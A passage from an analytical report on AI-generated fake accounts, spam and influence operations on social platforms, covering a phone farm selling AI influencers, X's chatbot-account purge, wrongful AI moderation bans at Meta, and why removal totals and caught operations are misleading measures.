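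Meta also found that AI has not yet automated a scam from beginning to end. Setting up a convincing financial business, moving money and laundering it remain difficult, which fits the view that payment is a chokepoint for fraud.

### A phone farm that TikTok did not stop

Doublespeed, an American start-up backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sells access to AI-generated influencers. It runs them from a phone farm, a large collection of real smartphones controlled by software. Outsiders know the scale of the operation because somebody hacked it. 404 Media reported that the hacker could control more than 1,000 phones, and that many of the accounts promoted products without disclosing that the posts were ads.

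The hacker also supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts, about half of which were actively advertising. Wilkins's *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated "Influencers" on Instagram* describes one persona, "Chloe Davis", with some 200 posts featuring an AI-generated woman, many of them selling a massage roller. Undisclosed ads break TikTok's rules, but Wilkins saw no sign that TikTok had taken action. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that Doublespeed was still running when someone broke in again.

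According to *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of 'Synthetic Influencers' to Manipulate Social Media*, one of Doublespeed's founders claimed that 15 accounts had brought a client 4.7 million views in less than four weeks. That is about 313,000 views per account, roughly a hundred times what the example account in the cost formula gets in a month. The founder was promoting the company and presumably chose its best result, and the figure counts views rather than sales. Still, a tenth of that reach would be far more than most of the influence operations in these reports achieved.

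Doublespeed used AI personas, automated posting and accounts that hid who controlled them, as scam centres and influence operations do, though it was neither. Doublespeed's openness is less surprising given TikTok's weak record at removing fake accounts in the NATO tests. A political client could presumably have bought the same service.

### X removes 42,000 chatbot accounts

In late July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply automatically to other people's posts. Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, posted about the removals for 24 hours as they happened. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects the posts. Most of the accounts had been publishing what Bier called "thought-leadership slop" about AI. Their owners wanted to gain followers and then sell paid promotion to AI companies. Bier said 99.99% of spam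 on X is economically motivated, but gave no data.

One spammer had changed method 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. Each method therefore lasted at most four or five days on average, including the time taken to devise the next. Bier said the team responded in 12 to 18 hours, whereas similar problems had once lasted for months. X's quick responses made spamming more laborious, but this spammer evidently still found it worth the effort.

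In February, X limited automated replies through its API, but in the purge five months later it still found tens of thousands of accounts automating replies. Some may have been left over from before the limits, but Bier's account of methods that X kept blocking suggests that spammers had moved to other routes, including one that used X's chatbot, Grok. Users quoted in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) welcomed the purge, though one still saw so many automated replies that it felt as if millions of bots were left.

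It is hard to tell whether 42,000 is a lot. In April, Bier had claimed that X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, according to Social Media Today, a rate that would remove 42,000 in under three and a half hours. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that, a month after the purge, X announced it had found a farm with 200,000 accounts, of which only 200 had posted against AI. Counting every account in the farm as part of the influence operation would overstate the operation's size a thousandfold.

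### Wrongful bans

X's purge also hit at least one real user, who asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. Some Meta users have fared much worse. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, accusing Hanson of fraud and deception. It rejected an appeal a week later and allowed no further review.

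That month, Meta had announced that AI would take over more account reviews and appeals. It later laid off thousands of employees, including people who did that work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta replies that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts reporters asked about. If both figures are right, the new tools are an improvement but could still make many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimated that about one in ten content removals was a mistake. If human staff removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, AI tools that made 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more correct removals would remove 1,077 posts, 87 of them wrongly, or about one in twelve. These figures are for posts, and Meta's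 error rate for whole accounts may be quite different.

A ban harms an honest user far more than it harms a campaign. A code seller can replace a Facebook account for 8 cents, but the Hansons could not replace nearly a million followers. Account theft makes the problem worse. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts, so the detector may have flagged them correctly, but Meta punished the wrong person. Rodney sent in identity documents and complained to a regulator, but got the accounts back only after the New York Times intervened.

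Influence operations can also exploit aggressive removal. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) notes that the wider Chinese effort used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. An automated system that trusted such reports would remove the dissidents' accounts. X's suspension with a quick review limits the damage better than Meta's permanent deletion, if someone competent does the review.

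### Totals of removed accounts

Meta's *Scam Protection Center* gives a total of 1.1 billion fake accounts removed from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 million a day. Uppbeat's *TikTok cracks down on AI spam* puts TikTok's total at more than 86 million for the first quarter of 2026. Neither number shows how well the platform is doing, because a total depends on two things:

accounts removed = fake accounts created × share caught

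If campaigns create 100 million fake accounts and the platform catches 90%, 10 million survive. If they then create 200 million and it catches 85%, 30 million survive. Removals nearly double, from 90 million to 170 million, but the number of surviving accounts triples. A platform that stopped most fake accounts at sign-up might report fewer removals because there would be fewer accounts to remove.

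Meta says it found 99.9% of the removed accounts before anyone reported them. This figure leaves out every account that Meta missed. It is also raised by accounts that nobody had reason to report, such as the 575,000 dormant ones in Pakistan. Victims don't always report scams either. Meta found that people often mistook the AI-generated bait in one gift-card fraud for ordinary spam, and that donors to fake animal charities never realised they had been scammed.

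The number of fake accounts active at a given time would be more useful than the number removed, as would the number of views they get or messages they send before removal. For fraud, the best measure is the money victims lose, though that also depends on banks and the police. Removal totals can still show how many wrongful bans a small error rate would produce. If one in a thousand of the 1.1 billion removals were a mistake, Meta would have removed over a million real people's accounts in three months.

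### Why caught operations have small audiences

Many of the influence operations in these reports reached few people. Friction may have held them back, but platforms may also catch weak campaigns more often than strong ones, or it may be hard to get strangers to pay attention to political messages.

The second explanation, selection, could produce the whole pattern on its own. Suppose 80 of 100 operations have small audiences and 20 have large ones, and platforms catch 60% of the small operations but 10% of the large ones. They would catch 48 small operations and 2 large ones, so 96% of published cases would have small audiences, compared with 80% of all operations. Selection could also work the other way, because large operations attract more reports and give investigators more reason to pursue them.

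Outsiders have found accounts with large audiences that platforms had missed. Science Feedback identified TikTok accounts in which AI-generated doctors gave health advice. Most had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account drew more than 14 million views. After the researchers shared their list, TikTok removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule. In July 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported on dozens of accounts run from outside Germany that had reached millions with potentially illegal videos. That same month, TikTok announced that it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI spam about politics, finance and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*).

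Journalists have their own bias, since they are less likely to cover an account that nobody watches. Most of their cases are also commercial, but commercial operators can draw large audiences to political material too. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes "ghost creators" who reach millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats, in which paid actors read AI-written scripts. Political content can therefore find a large audience, though a contractor who posts dull memes to satisfy a government client may not.

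Meta's assessment is that behavioural detection still works against AI-run influence operations. Its evidence is the networks in its report, which were exposed through behavioural signals, technical traces and network analysis. The weakness of this evidence is that an operation that evaded all three methods would not be in the report, however large it was.

Different data could help to tell the three explanations apart.

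| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Friction works | The same campaign reaches more people where controls are looser | Views of one campaign on several platforms, or before and after a staged change |
| Weak campaigns get caught | Operations that platforms missed have larger audiences | Lists of operations that outsiders found independently |
| Attention is hard to win | Honest new accounts with similar posts also reach few people | Views of honest accounts of the same age and subject |

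A little evidence supports the third explanation. The campaign against Takaichi did badly on X, YouTube and Pixiv, and it is unlikely that all three held it back equally. The Rybar tweets suggest that a campaign also needs an established audience, but friction may stop it from building one, in which case the first and third explanations overlap.

For the second explanation, researchers could borrow a method that biologists use to count animals they can't see. Suppose Meta finds 12 networks, outside investigators working separately find 10, and 3 networks are on both lists. Meta has found 3 of the outsiders' 10, so it probably catches about 30% of all networks, and its 12 would imply a total of

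12 × 10 / 3 = 40

Together, the two groups know of 19 networks, which leaves about 21 that nobody has found. The estimate is too low if some networks are easy for everyone to spot, because the lists then overlap more than they would by chance. The lists also have to be independent, so the fake think tank would not count as a match between OpenAI and Meta, because one company told the other about it.

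Only the platforms have the view counts for the other two tests. Doppelganger would be a good subject for the EU procedure that lets regulators order access to internal data, because it has targeted France and Germany for years. Researchers could compare its ads with those of honest new advertisers and count the campaign's views in the weeks before and after each change in Meta's defences.
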